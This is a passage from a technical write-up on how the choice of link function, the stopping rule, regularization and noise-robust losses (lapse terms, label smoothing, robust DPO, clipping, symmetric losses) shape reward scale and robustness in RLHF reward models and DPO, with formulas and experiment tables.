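| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 8.1 | 5.4 | 0.0001% | 0.000003% |

Between 10,000 and a million steps, the logistic gap grows by 2.7 on the matched scale, while the normal gap grows by only 1.0. The predicted chance of a reversal still falls faster under the normal link. After $t$ steps, it is about $1/(2t\log t)$, compared with about $1/t$ under the logistic link.

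The same growth rates appear when many comparisons share parameters. Soudry and colleagues prove that, for losses with an exponential tail such as the logistic, the parameter vector equals $\hat\theta\log t$ plus a remainder that stays bounded for almost all datasets. Here $\hat\theta$ is the shortest vector that gives every training comparison a gap of at least 1. The hardest comparisons therefore reach gaps of about $\log t$, and easier ones reach larger multiples of $\log t$.

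*Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extends the analysis to other tails. If the gradient weight is $e^{-f(\Delta)}$, the scale grows like $f^{-1}(\log t)$. For the normal link, one of the paper's examples, $f(\Delta)$ is close to $\Delta^2/2$, so the scale again grows like $\sqrt{2\log t}$. The proof assumes that the directions of the parameters and the gradients both converge.

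The slower growth under the normal link has a drawback, because the parameter vector turns toward $\hat\theta$ as its scale grows. This direction orders the training comparisons with the widest margin for error. Nacson and colleagues bound the remaining shortfall in that margin by a multiple of $1/\log t$ for the logistic loss and $1/\sqrt{2\log t}$ for a normal tail. After a million steps, these factors are 0.07 and 0.19. The researchers suggest that this difference may explain why practitioners prefer exponential tails to the normal one, although the bound for faster-decaying tails is tight on some datasets and loose on others.

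All these rates are for gradient descent with a fixed step size. Nacson and colleagues also tried dividing each gradient by the current loss, which cancels the slowdown. With their step size of $1/\sqrt{t+1}$, the parameter vector grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{t}$ instead of $\log t$. Optimizers in the Adam family, which developers mostly use for language models, divide each gradient by a running average of its recent size, so they can inflate rewards faster than the table suggests.

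### The gap at which training effectively ends

In practice, a comparison stops affecting the fit once its gradient weight is negligible relative to the noise from other comparisons. Suppose this happens at a weight of $10^{-4}$ in each link's own units.

Under the logistic link, the weight equals the predicted chance of a reversal. The gap is then $\log 9{,}999 = 9.2$, or 5.4 on the matched scale, and the predicted chance is 1 in 10,000. Under the normal link, setting $\varphi(\Delta) = 10^{-4}$ gives

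$$\Delta = \sqrt{2\log\frac{0.399}{10^{-4}}} = 4.1,$$

where the predicted chance of a reversal is $2.3\times10^{-5}$, or about 1 in 43,000. The normal link therefore produces smaller rewards but more extreme probabilities. At large gaps its weight is roughly $\Delta$ times the reversal chance, so the weight can still be $10^{-4}$ when the reversal chance is only about a quarter of that.

The choice of units hardly affects this result. If the tolerance applies per normal unit under both links, the logistic gap is 5.7 on the matched scale and its reversal chance is $5.9\times10^{-5}$, still more than twice the chance under the normal link. These probabilities may not match how often judges actually reverse such comparisons. If judges reverse 1 in 200, the logistic prediction in the original units is 50 times too low and the normal prediction is more than 200 times too low.

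### How flipped labels limit the gap

Contradictory labels can prevent this growth. Suppose a group of comparisons looks the same to the model, judges always intend to choose the better option, and a share ε of the labels is reversed. The average loss for the group is

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log F(\Delta) - \varepsilon\log F(-\Delta).$$

When a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels are flipped, the expected loss is smallest where $F(\Delta) = 1-\varepsilon$, so the reward gap $\Delta$ settles at $F^{-1}(1-\varepsilon)$. With a flip rate of 5%, this limit is $\log 19 = 2.94$ under the logistic link (1.73 on the matched scale) and 1.64 under the normal link. With a flip rate of 0.5%, the limits on the matched scale are 3.11 and 2.58. At its limit, each link predicts a reversal with probability equal to the flip rate. Genuine disagreement among judges lowers the limits further.

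The limit disappears if the model can tell the flipped comparisons from the others. Suppose 100 comparisons share one parameter θ, five of them have reversed labels, and each of those five also has its own parameter $b$. The 95 correct comparisons have a gap of θ and the flipped ones have a gap of $b - \theta$. While $b$ is zero, θ settles at the limit. As training raises $b$, the flipped comparisons push θ down less, so θ rises again. When the model gives each flipped label a probability of 95%, the upward and downward pushes on θ balance at 3.49 on the matched scale under the logistic link and 2.91 under the normal link. Setting θ = 1 and $b$ = 2 orders all 100 comparisons as labeled, so the data are separable and both parameters can grow without limit.

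A large neural network has no separate parameter for each comparison, but it can use incidental details of a prompt or response in the same way. A developer can check for memorization by flipping a small random share of the training labels and tracking the model's reward gaps on those comparisons. If the model starts giving higher rewards to the responses that the flipped labels mark as preferred, it is memorizing those labels and the limit is failing.

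### Stopping tolerance and β in DPO

A version of the same stopping problem arises when DPO trains a policy (the language model that produces responses). DPO's reward gap is $\beta m$, where the margin $m$ is the increase in the preferred response's log-probability since the start of training, minus the increase in the other response's.

Kruzhilov assumes that training stops when the derivative of the loss with respect to $m$ falls to a tolerance τ. For the logistic link, solving $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m) = \tau$ gives

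$$m = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right), \qquad \beta > 2\tau.$$

With β = 1 and τ = $10^{-4}$, this is the gap of 9.2 found above. If β is at most 2τ, the initial derivative, β/2, is no larger than the tolerance and the policy barely moves. As β rises above 2τ, the final margin increases to a peak of $0.278/\tau$ at β ≈ 4.6τ and then declines. This contradicts the usual reading of β, that a smaller value always lets the policy move further from the starting model.

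With the normal link, the margin curve has the same shape. The policy barely changes when β is below 1.25τ, and the margin peaks at $0.29/\tau$ when β ≈ 2.9τ. A developer who switches from the logistic to the normal link at a small β could therefore end up on the other side of the peak.

Kruzhilov tested the logistic formula by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on HelpSteer3, a set of human comparisons, using plain stochastic gradient descent with a fixed learning rate setting. The KL divergence in the table measures how far the trained model's output probabilities moved from those of the starting model. The last column is the mean reward gap, which is β times the mean margin.

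| β | Mean margin on held-out pairs | KL divergence per token | Mean reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 16.2 | 0.042 | 0.008 |
| 0.001 | 28.1 | 0.353 | 0.028 |
| 0.0025 | 152 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| 0.003 | 152 | 0.994 | 0.46 |
| 0.01 | 75.1 | 0.540 | 0.75 |
| 0.04 | 29.4 | 0.130 | 1.2 |
| 0.3 | 12.3 | 0.010 | 3.7 |

The margin and the KL divergence both peak near β = 0.0025 to 0.003, while the reward gap rises throughout. The location of the peak implies a tolerance of about $6.0\times10^{-4}$, and fitting the whole curve gives $6.4\times10^{-4}$. Both estimates use the same runs, so their agreement is only a check of internal consistency. The fitted curve also needs a multiplier of about 0.35, because the formula describes a single pair and the data are averages over many. The formula explains the rise and fall but predicts the exact scale poorly. Even with the multiplier, it predicts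 a margin of about 7 at β = 0.3, well below the observed 12.3.

AdamW, a version of Adam that includes weight decay, cancels most of the effect of β on step size over the usual range of 0.01 to 0.2. Kruzhilov estimates that at the start of training in two AdamW runs, half of this cancellation was lost at β ≈ $10^{-5}$ and β ≈ $6.5\times10^{-7}$, which are far below the usual range.

Kruzhilov compared two runs on another dataset, UltraFeedback, one with β = 0.01 and the other with half the learning rate and β = 0.02. After six epochs (passes through the data), the held-out losses were 0.5210 and 0.5219, but the KL divergences were 0.814 and 0.278. Win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, differed by about 14 percentage points. The loss depends only on the product $\beta m$, so a large margin with a small β can give the same loss as a small margin with a large β. An auditor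 should therefore record the margin and the KL divergence along with the loss.

Kruzhilov proposes dividing the loss by β, which does not change where its minimum lies. The derivative then starts at the same size for every β, and the final margin falls steadily as β rises. This makes runs easier to compare, but separable data still have no finite best margin.

### Stopping early

Early stopping limits the scale without changing the loss. Wu and colleagues prove that gradient descent on a linear logistic model, stopped at the right time, gives probabilities that approach the true ones as the amount of data grows. If it runs to convergence on separable noisy data, the expected loss on new data is infinite and the error in the probabilities does not shrink to zero. In their simulation, with 1,000 observations and 2,000 features, both the loss and the error rate on new data rose once the model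 fit every training label.

Their stopping time depends on the unknown true parameters, so in practice a developer stops when the loss on held-out comparisons is lowest. Held-out accuracy is a poor substitute for this loss. In an experiment by Soudry and colleagues, an image classifier's error rate on held-out data fell from 12.4% at epoch 50 to 8.9% at epoch 4,000, while the loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18. They advise watching the error rate because the rising loss mostly reflects growing weights. That advice suits a classifier whose users need only the most likely class, but not a reward model, whose scale affects both its probabilities and any policy trained on it.

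The held-out loss eventually rises under either link if the model misorders even one held-out comparison. If that comparison's gap is $-a$ times the smallest training gap, its loss grows like $a\log t$ under the logistic link. Under the normal link, the size of the gap grows only like $a\sqrt{2\log t}$, but the loss is roughly half the gap's square, or $a^2\log t$. The normal link's slower reward growth therefore does not stop the held-out loss from rising, and when $a$ exceeds 1 the loss grows faster than under the logistic link.

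Many developers make only one pass through the comparisons, which in effect stops training early. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), for example, trained its reward models for a summarization task for one epoch on 278,496 pairs, using AdamW. One pass gives the model little opportunity to memorize individual labels, though duplicate or near-duplicate pairs can weaken this protection.

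### Penalizing the weights or the rewards

Weight decay pulls the parameters toward zero at every step. In a linear model with plain gradient descent it is equivalent to adding $\tfrac{\kappa}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss, the same penalty as a Gaussian prior. For one comparison with a feature difference of length 1, the gap stops growing where the pull equals the push:

$$\kappa\,\Delta = w(\Delta).$$

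A penalty on the rewards themselves, $\kappa(r_A^2 + r_B^2)$, leads to the same equation, because for a given gap $\Delta$ the penalty is smallest when the two rewards are $\Delta/2$ and $-\Delta/2$. With either penalty, the best reward scale for separable data is finite under both links.

The coefficient has to change with the link, because the same κ penalizes a logistic gap $1.702^2 \approx 2.9$ times as much as the equivalent normal gap. The table therefore uses κ for the logistic link and 2.9κ for the normal link.

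| κ | Gap, logistic (matched) | Gap, normal | Reversal chance, logistic | Reversal chance, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.97 | 1.98 | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| 0.001 | 3.08 | 2.79 | 0.52% | 0.26% |
| 0.0001 | 4.25 | 3.46 | 0.072% | 0.027% |

A strong penalty keeps the reward gaps small, where the logistic and normal curves nearly agree, so the choice of link matters little. As the penalty weakens, the logistic gap grows faster and the probabilities under the normal link become more extreme, as they did with the stopping tolerance. In a deep network the reward is not linear in the weights, so the table shows the direction of the effect but cannot be used to choose a weight decay setting.

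Weight decay and early stopping have similar effects. Wu and colleagues compare the path of gradient descent with the solutions for every strength of weight decay. For smooth convex losses, which include the logistic and normal losses in a linear model, suitably paired parameter vectors differ in length by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415 and in direction by at most 45 degrees. A factor of 3 in reward scale is still large enough to matter, so it is worth measuring the scale with either method.

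Reward centering mainly fixes the zero point of the rewards, not their scale. It adds the penalty $(r_A + r_B)^2$, which *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes as a way to reduce the underdetermination of reward models. The penalty is zero for rewards of 1 and −1, and also for rewards of 100 and −100, so the gap can keep growing under either link. The penalty restricts the gap only when comparisons overlap. If A beats B and B beats C, a zero penalty on both pairs would require A and C to have equal rewards, which contradicts the labels.

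The experiments for *BaseReward* (2025), a reward model for text and images, varied the weight of this penalty from 0 to 0.1, and the final configuration left it out. That choice provides little evidence about reward scale, because the penalty does not limit the size of a single gap.

### Using graded preferences to set the scale

Judges can also give direct information about scale by saying how much better one response is. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains reward models on grades such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". The model learns thresholds that divide the range of reward gaps into one interval per grade. For a "slightly better" label, the loss then penalizes a gap that is too large as well as one that is too small.

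The grades don't fix the scale, since multiplying every reward and threshold by the same positive number keeps each gap in its interval. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if every gap lies in the right interval, scaling up the rewards and thresholds together always lowers the loss. In their experiments, the thresholds grew without limit until they added a penalty on the squared thresholds. The penalty limits the gaps for the middle grades, but the top grade's interval has no upper end, so the loss still falls as the gap grows, and only parameters shared with other comparisons can limit it.

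They compared this method with ordinary Bradley–Terry training, using Llama-3.1-8B and the same dataset. On RewardBench, a test set for reward models, the Bradley–Terry model misordered 433 pairs, by an average of 3.83 reward units and by as much as 20. The graded model misordered 282, by an average of 0.50 and never by more than 2.5. The graded model therefore ranks pairs better, but its errors are smaller partly because its overall reward scale is smaller. Dividing each error by the model's typical reward gap would make the comparison fairer.

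Scale inflation can make probabilities extreme. If a reward model scores the wrong response 20 higher than the right one, the logistic link gives the correct order a probability of about 2 in a billion, and the loss is 20. Under the normal link, the equivalent gap of −11.8 would give a loss of 72.

Llama 2's developers used the grades differently. They subtracted a fixed margin $k$ from the gap before applying the logistic loss. Afsharrad and colleagues list margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for successively weaker preferences. Subtracting a margin increases the reward scale. With the stopping weight of $10^{-4}$, a margin of 3 raises the final logistic gap from 9.2 to 12.2.

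### What the scale does to a policy

Reward scale would be harmless if the rewards served only to rank responses. In reinforcement learning, however, the developer usually maximizes the average reward minus λ times the KL divergence from the starting model. As Kruzhilov recalls, the best policy for this objective is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda},$$

where $\pi_{\text{start}}(y)$ is the starting model's probability of response $y$. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving λ.

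Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give two responses, and λ is 1. With the logistic gap of 9.2 from the stopping example, the best policy gives the better response with odds of about 10,000 to 1. With the normal gap of 4.1, the odds are 59 to 1. Multiplying the normal rewards by 1.702 to match the units raises the odds to about 1,000 to 1, still about a tenth of the logistic odds. A developer who changes the link or trains the reward model for longer therefore needs to tune λ again.

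If the rewards are too large for the chosen λ, the penalty has little effect on the policy. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) explains that maximizing reward without such a penalty favors policies that give nearly the same response every time, and that the penalty also guards against overfitting to noisy preferences. Inflating the reward scale at a fixed λ moves the policy toward that unpenalized case.

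Rewards that are too close together cause the opposite problem. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves an upper bound on the policy's gradient that goes to zero as the reward minus the KL term becomes constant across the policy's own responses. A heavily penalized reward model can therefore slow policy training even if it ranks responses well. Huge gaps between good and nonsensical responses don't prevent this if the policy mostly produces good responses and their rewards are almost the same.

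A simple safeguard is to standardize the rewards before policy training, using the mean and standard deviation from a fixed set of responses. This removes inflation that multiplies every reward by the same factor, but it does not make the links equivalent. If judges prefer one response to a baseline 60% of the time and another to the same baseline 99.9% of the time, the second reward gap is 17 times the first under the logistic link and 12 times under the normal link. Standardizing leaves both ratios unchanged, so a policy trained on the logistic rewards still has relatively more to gain from responses that judges prefer almost unanimously.

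## Limiting the influence of mislabeled comparisons

A developer who suspects that some labels are reversed can include label errors in the model, or can change the loss to reduce the influence of labels to which the model assigns low probability. Either approach can keep one bad label from dominating the fit, but they affect the predicted probabilities and the reward scale differently.

### Adding a lapse term

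A lapse term assumes that a share ε of labels is reversed whatever the reward gap. The recorded label then has probability $\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)F(\Delta)$, and the loss is

$$-\log\bigl(\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,F(\Delta)\bigr).$$

Since $F$ is never negative, the loss cannot exceed $-\log\varepsilon$, which is 3.0 for a flip rate of 5%. Differentiating gives a gradient weight of

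$$\frac{f(\Delta)}{F(\Delta)}\cdot\frac{(1-2\varepsilon)\,F(\Delta)}{\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\,F(\Delta)}.$$

The left fraction is the ordinary weight. For the right one, suppose that judges decide a share 2ε of labels by tossing a coin. This reverses a share ε of all labels, so the model is the same. By Bayes' rule, the right fraction is then the probability that the label was a real judgment. The University of Edinburgh's *A robust logistic regression model* derives the logistic version this way and points out that extreme outliers have almost no effect on the fit.

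The next table uses a flip rate of 5% and gives weights per normal unit on the matched scale.

| Gap | Logistic | Logistic with lapse term | Normal | Normal with lapse term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| −1 | 1.44 | 1.06 | 1.53 | 1.13 |
| −2 | 1.65 | 0.60 | 2.37 | 0.69 |
| −3 | 1.69 | 0.17 | 3.28 | 0.08 |
| −4 | 1.70 | 0.03 | 4.23 | 0.002 |

With the lapse term, the normal weight peaks at 1.14 at a gap of −1.15, and the logistic weight peaks at 1.07 at −0.86. Both weights then fall toward zero as the gap becomes more negative, and most of the difference between the links disappears. More of the difference remains when the flip rate ε is smaller. At ε = 0.5%, the peaks are 1.95 for the normal link and 1.48 for the logistic link.

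Including ε makes the loss non-convex, so gradient descent can settle in a poor local minimum. The developer also has to choose ε. The University of Edinburgh notes suggest setting it by hand, trying a grid of values or fitting it along with the other parameters. Another guide is the level at which the share of reversed comparisons stops falling as the reward gap grows.

A lapse term also removes one limit on reward scale. Without it, reversed labels stop a group's gap from growing past $F^{-1}(1-\varepsilon)$. If the lapse term accounts for those reversals, the best value of $F$ is 1 and the gap can grow without bound. A developer who adds a lapse term therefore still needs early stopping or a penalty on the rewards.

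### Label smoothing and the flip correction

Label smoothing treats every label as partly wrong. If $\ell(\Delta)$ is the likelihood loss, the smoothed loss is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(\Delta) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-\Delta).$$

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) uses Jensen's inequality to show that the smoothed loss is an upper bound on the lapse loss. The bound is very loose for surprising labels. At a gap of −6 under the normal link, the lapse loss is 3.0 and the smoothed loss is 19.7.

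Label smoothing does little to limit the influence of a mislabeled comparison. Under the logistic link, it subtracts ε from every weight, so an extreme error still has weight $1-\varepsilon$. Under the normal link, the weight at a gap of −3 drops only from 3.28 to 3.12. Smoothing does limit the reward scale. Once $F(\Delta)$ exceeds $1-\varepsilon$ for a correctly ordered comparison, its gradient reduces the gap. At a gap of 3, the size of this gradient is 0.07 under the logistic link and 0.16 under the normal. As the gap increases, it levels off at 0.085 under the logistic link but keeps growing under the normal.

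Smoothing also biases the probabilities toward one half. It is equivalent to adding random flips to the labels (Menon, 2020, *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?*). If 5% of labels are already reversed, smoothing by 5% makes the model fit them as if 9.5% were reversed. The paper still finds smoothing competitive with methods that correct the loss for noise.

The flip correction of Chowdhury and colleagues, which they call robust DPO, subtracts the opposite label's loss where smoothing adds it:

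$$\hat\ell(\Delta) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(\Delta) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-\Delta)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

Suppose the intended label has gap $\Delta$. The recorded label has gap $\Delta$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and gap $-\Delta$ with probability $\varepsilon$. Averaging the corrected loss $\hat\ell$ over these two cases cancels the $\ell(-\Delta)$ terms and leaves $\ell(\Delta)$ with coefficient $\bigl((1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2\bigr)/(1-2\varepsilon) = 1$, so the corrected loss on noisy labels equals, on average, the ordinary loss on clean labels.

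On a single comparison it behaves very differently. Under the logistic link $\ell(-\Delta) = \ell(\Delta) + \Delta$, so the formula simplifies to

$$\hat\ell(\Delta) = \ell(\Delta) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,\Delta.$$

Under the logistic link, $\ell(\Delta)$ approaches zero as the gap grows, and the corrected loss falls linearly toward minus infinity. Under the normal link, $\ell(-\Delta)$ grows like $\Delta^2/2$, so the corrected loss falls quadratically and is no longer convex. With ε = 5%, a comparison that the model already orders correctly by 5 normal units still has a gradient weight of 0.29, compared with 0.0000015 without the correction.

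This makes the scale problem much worse. In the example of a single correctly ordered comparison, the ordinary logistic gap grows like $\log t$ after $t$ steps. With the correction, the logistic gap grows in proportion to $t$ and the normal gap grows exponentially, doubling about every 13 steps. The same failure can affect a large group of comparisons that have the same gap, because the group's total corrected loss has no lower bound if the fraction of reversed labels happens to be below ε.

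The correction also increases the influence of every mislabeled comparison, because it raises the logistic weight by $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ whether the label is right or wrong, as Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge. In their error bounds, the number of comparisons needed grows by a factor of about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, which is 1.23 at a flip rate of 5% and 25 at 40%. They note that the bounds extend to the normal link, but their proofs assume bounded rewards, which rules out the runaway growth.

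In a 2024 experiment, GPT-2 Large was trained to write positive film reviews from comparisons with 40% of the labels flipped. After 1,000 steps, the mean reward was 0.99 with the flip correction, the same as with DPO on clean labels. It was 0.88 with ordinary DPO and 0.83 with smoothing. In newer experiments, described below, the correction had almost no benefit.

### Links with heavier tails

If the noise follows a Student-t distribution with ν degrees of freedom, the chance of a reversal at a gap of $-x$ shrinks like $x^{-\nu}$, so the loss grows like $\nu\log x$ and the gradient weight falls like $\nu/x$. Statisticians call this a robit model, or a cauchit model when the noise is Cauchy.

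As with Cauchy noise, the falling weight offsets a growing feature gap, so an extreme comparison has bounded influence. That influence does not go to zero, though it would with a lapse term. Liu gives the limit of the weight times the gap as ν + 1, but working through the formula gives ν.

This protection need not change the middle of the curve. Liu finds that a Student-t curve with seven degrees of freedom, rescaled by 1.5484, stays within 0.0006 of the logistic curve. On the matched scale, the Student-t weight is 1.51 at a gap of −3, compared with 1.69 for the logistic link. At −6, the Student-t weight falls to 1.02, while the logistic weight is 1.70 and the normal weight is 6.16. A Cauchy curve with the same slope at zero as the normal has a weight of only 0.32 at −3.

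A heavy-tailed link fits poorly on pairs where judges nearly always agree. The same Cauchy curve predicts that judges reverse 8% of comparisons at a gap of 3, which is far too many for most data. The loss is also nonconvex, and ν is hard to estimate.

### A bounded loss for normal probabilities

The normal link's growing weight comes from the likelihood loss, so a developer can keep the normal curve and use a different loss. Shamir and Warmuth (2025), in *Selective Matching Losses*, describe a general recipe. The derivative of a matching loss is the link at the predicted score minus the link at the observed score, and integrating this difference gives the loss. For a comparison labeled in favor of the first option, the observed value is 1, and the loss is

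$$M(\Delta) = \int_\Delta^\infty \bigl(1-\Phi(z)\bigr)\,dz = \varphi(\Delta) - \Delta\,\Phi(-\Delta).$$

Because $\varphi'(\Delta) = -\Delta\varphi(\Delta)$, the terms containing $\Delta\varphi(\Delta)$ cancel in the derivative, leaving $M'(\Delta) = -\Phi(-\Delta)$. The gradient weight is therefore $\Phi(-\Delta)$, which never exceeds 1. At a gap of −5, the loss is 5.0, compared with 15.1 for the likelihood loss. The curvature $\varphi(\Delta)$ is positive everywhere, so the loss is convex.

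It also recovers the right probabilities. Suppose judges choose the first option with probability $P$. If the model assigns a gap of Δ, the expected loss is $P\,M(\Delta) + (1-P)\,M(-\Delta)$, and its derivative is

$$-P\,\Phi(-\Delta) + (1-P)\,\Phi(\Delta) = \Phi(\Delta) - P.$$

This is zero only when $\Phi(\Delta) = P$, and because the loss is strictly convex, that point is its unique minimum. The argument extends to a linear reward with true parameters $\theta_*$. Each comparison's expected derivative then contains the factor $\Phi(\theta\cdot d) - \Phi(\theta_*\cdot d)$, which is zero at $\theta = \theta_*$. If the feature differences span every direction, no other parameters minimize the loss.

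The same integral with a logistic curve gives $\log(1+e^{-\Delta})$, the ordinary logistic loss. So the logistic link's weight is bounded because two losses coincide, which does not happen with the normal link. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) explains in general why pairing a loss with its own link makes it convex.

Elo's rule, used in chess for decades, changes a rating by a constant times the actual score minus the expected score. When the expected score comes from the normal curve, this update is a gradient step on the matching loss. A step on the normal likelihood loss would move the ratings 3.3 times as far after an upset at a gap of 3.

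The matching loss caps the weight, but if the noise is normal and every label is genuine, it is slightly less efficient than maximum likelihood. For a one-feature reward with equal numbers of comparisons at gaps of 1, 2 and 3, it needs about 4% more comparisons for the same precision.

The earlier example, with 100 ordinary comparisons and one reversed comparison that has a feature gap of 10, shows that the cap does not protect against extreme features. The table gives each method's predicted probability for an ordinary comparison, using a flip rate of 5% for methods that need one.

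| Loss | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic likelihood | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Normal likelihood | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Normal, matching loss | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Logistic, smoothed | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Normal, smoothed | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Logistic, flip correction | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Normal, flip correction | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Student-t likelihood, ν = 7 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Cauchy likelihood | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Either link with lapse term | 0.88 | 0.88 |

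The starting values differ because the lapse term and the flip correction estimate how often judges intend to choose the option with the higher feature value, whereas smoothing shrinks the observed share of those choices. With the matching loss, the normal link resists mislabeled comparisons exactly as much as the logistic link does. Smoothing and the flip correction barely change the damage these comparisons cause. At a feature gap of 30, the logistic probability falls to 0.54, but the Student-t probability stays at 0.79.

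A convex loss cannot be bounded unless it is constant, so stronger protection against mislabeled comparisons requires a non-convex loss. *Robust Bi-Tempered Logistic Loss Based on Bregman Divergences* (2019) gives up convexity by pairing a loss with a link that has a heavier tail than the loss's matching link.

Shamir and Warmuth also suggest the opposite for ranking tasks, a link that becomes steeper at large score differences. They reason that label noise may cause many of the small differences. This can make sense when the data record reliable score differences. With single yes-or-no labels, the preference curve already accounts for inconsistent labels on close pairs, and a steeper penalty would make labeling errors more damaging on pairs where one option is clearly better.

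### Clipping the gradient

Many training programs already clip gradients. They usually average the gradients in a batch and, if the length of the average exceeds a threshold τ, scale the average down to length τ. This prevents a huge step, but it also shrinks the contribution of every comparison in the batch, including the correctly labeled ones.

In a batch of 64 comparisons with a gradient clipping threshold of 0.3, suppose 63 have options that differ by one unit along the same feature and a reward gap of 1 that agrees with the label. The other has a reversed label, a reward gap of −10 and a feature difference of 10 along another feature. Under the normal link, the 63 ordinary comparisons alone produce an average gradient of length 0.28, which is below the threshold. The outlier raises the length to 1.60, so clipping reduces the ordinary comparisons' effect by 81%, and the step points almost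 entirely along the outlier's feature. Under the logistic link, the length is 0.37, and clipping reduces the ordinary comparisons' effect by 19%.

Clipping each comparison separately avoids this. *Can Gradient Clipping Mitigate Label Noise?* (Menon, Rawat and colleagues, 2020) shows that capping the derivative with respect to the gap is equivalent to replacing the steep part of the loss with a straight line. The largest logistic weight on the matched scale is 1.702. Under the normal link, a cap at that value applies at gaps below about −1.22.

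Clipping changes the meaning of the fitted gap. The fit balances when $P\,w(\Delta) = (1-P)\,w(-\Delta)$, and clipping reduces only the larger of the two weights. At a fitted gap of 3 with this cap, the balance implies a reversal rate of 0.26%, while $\Phi(-3)$ is 0.13%. Reading the probability from the normal curve therefore underestimates the reversal rate by half. The matching loss has a similar cap but avoids this bias, so it is the better choice when the probabilities matter.

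Per-comparison clipping also leaves the loss convex, and Menon and colleagues prove that this can be fatal. For any threshold, they construct data that a linear model can classify perfectly but on which random flips reduce the best clipped fit to guessing. Their remedy is to cap the derivative with respect to the predicted probability. The derivative of $-\log F$ with respect to $F$ is $-1/F$, so a cap of τ changes the gradient weight to

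$$\min\!\left(\frac{1}{F(\Delta)},\,\tau\right) f(\Delta).$$

When $F$ is below $1/\tau$, a comparison's weight is proportional to the noise density, so it falls toward zero as the gap becomes more negative. With $\tau = 10$, the weight at a gap of −3 is 0.04 under the normal link and 0.10 under the logistic, and the loss is at most $1+\log 10 \approx 3.3$. *Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning* (2024) also recommends clipping the loss gradient with respect to probabilities, because clipping parameter gradients still lets outliers influence the fit.

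### Symmetric losses

A symmetric loss satisfies $\ell(\Delta)+\ell(-\Delta) = K$ for some constant $K$. An example is the sigmoid loss $\sigma(-\Delta)$, for which $K = 1$. If a share ε of labels is reversed at random and $R$ is the average loss on the intended labels, the average loss on the recorded labels is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,R + \varepsilon\,(K-R) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,R + \varepsilon K.$$

For any flip rate below one half, this increases with $R$, so the best model on the noisy labels is also the best on the clean ones, and finding it doesn't require knowing the flip rate. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to noise that favors one position in the pair. Swapping the options reverses the label, so such noise affects the loss in the same way as random flips at the average rate.

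The normal version of the sigmoid loss is $\Phi(-\Delta)$. Under either link, the gradient weight is the noise density, which is the same at Δ and −Δ and approaches zero in both tails. The unhinged loss, $1-\Delta$, is also symmetric but has a weight of 1 at every gap, so symmetry alone does not guarantee that the weight approaches zero.

Symmetric losses recover which option judges prefer, but not how strongly they prefer it. If judges choose A over B 84% of the time, the average sigmoid loss for that pair is $0.16 + 0.68\,\sigma(-\Delta)$. This loss keeps falling as the reward gap $\Delta$ grows, just as it would if judges always chose A. The same happens with $\Phi(-\Delta)$. So a developer cannot infer preference probabilities from these rewards, and the reward scale depends on when training stops.

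Nishimori and colleagues first tested reward models on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, where larger digits had higher rewards. With 40% of labels flipped, models trained with the sigmoid loss picked the larger digit in 68.8% of test pairs, compared with 58.3% for the logistic loss. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.2 3B-Instruct on 20,000 comparisons from each of two datasets, and GPT-4o-mini judged the responses against reference answers. The table gives win rates in percent.

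| Loss | Anthropic HH, no added flips | Anthropic HH, 40% flips | UltraFeedback, no added flips | UltraFeedback, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | 84.5 | 79.6 | 60.3 | 55.5 |
| Smoothed | 84.3 | 79.7 | 60.2 | 54.4 |
| Flip correction | 84.4 | 79.7 | 60.4 | 55.2 |
| Ramp (symmetric) | 85.5 | 79.7 | 61.2 | 59.5 |
| Sigmoid (symmetric) | 85.8 | 82.1 | 63.3 | 60.7 |

The flip correction was given the true flip rate and still did no better than ordinary DPO. On UltraFeedback, the sigmoid loss led DPO by 5.2 points with 40% flips, but it already led by 3.0 points with none added. That initial lead may be due to errors in the original labels, or the sigmoid loss may have trained better at the shared setting of β = 0.1. Only the increase of about 2 points clearly reflects resistance to the added flips.

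### Hölder-DPO

Another way to make the loss redescend is to multiply the gradient by a power of the probability that the model assigned to the label. Hayashi and Eguchi study such losses for general links, including the normal, and prove that they bound the influence of extreme observations. The family includes the Brier score, the squared difference between the label and its predicted probability, which still recovers the right probabilities, unlike a symmetric loss. Its gradient weight under the normal link is $2\,\varphi(\Delta)\,\Phi(-\Delta)$, which is 0.009 at a gap of −3.

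Hölder-DPO, by Fujisawa and colleagues, applies this idea to language models. In practice it minimizes the average over recorded comparisons of

$$-(1+\gamma)\,\sigma(\Delta)^{\gamma} + \gamma\,\sigma(\Delta)^{1+\gamma},$$

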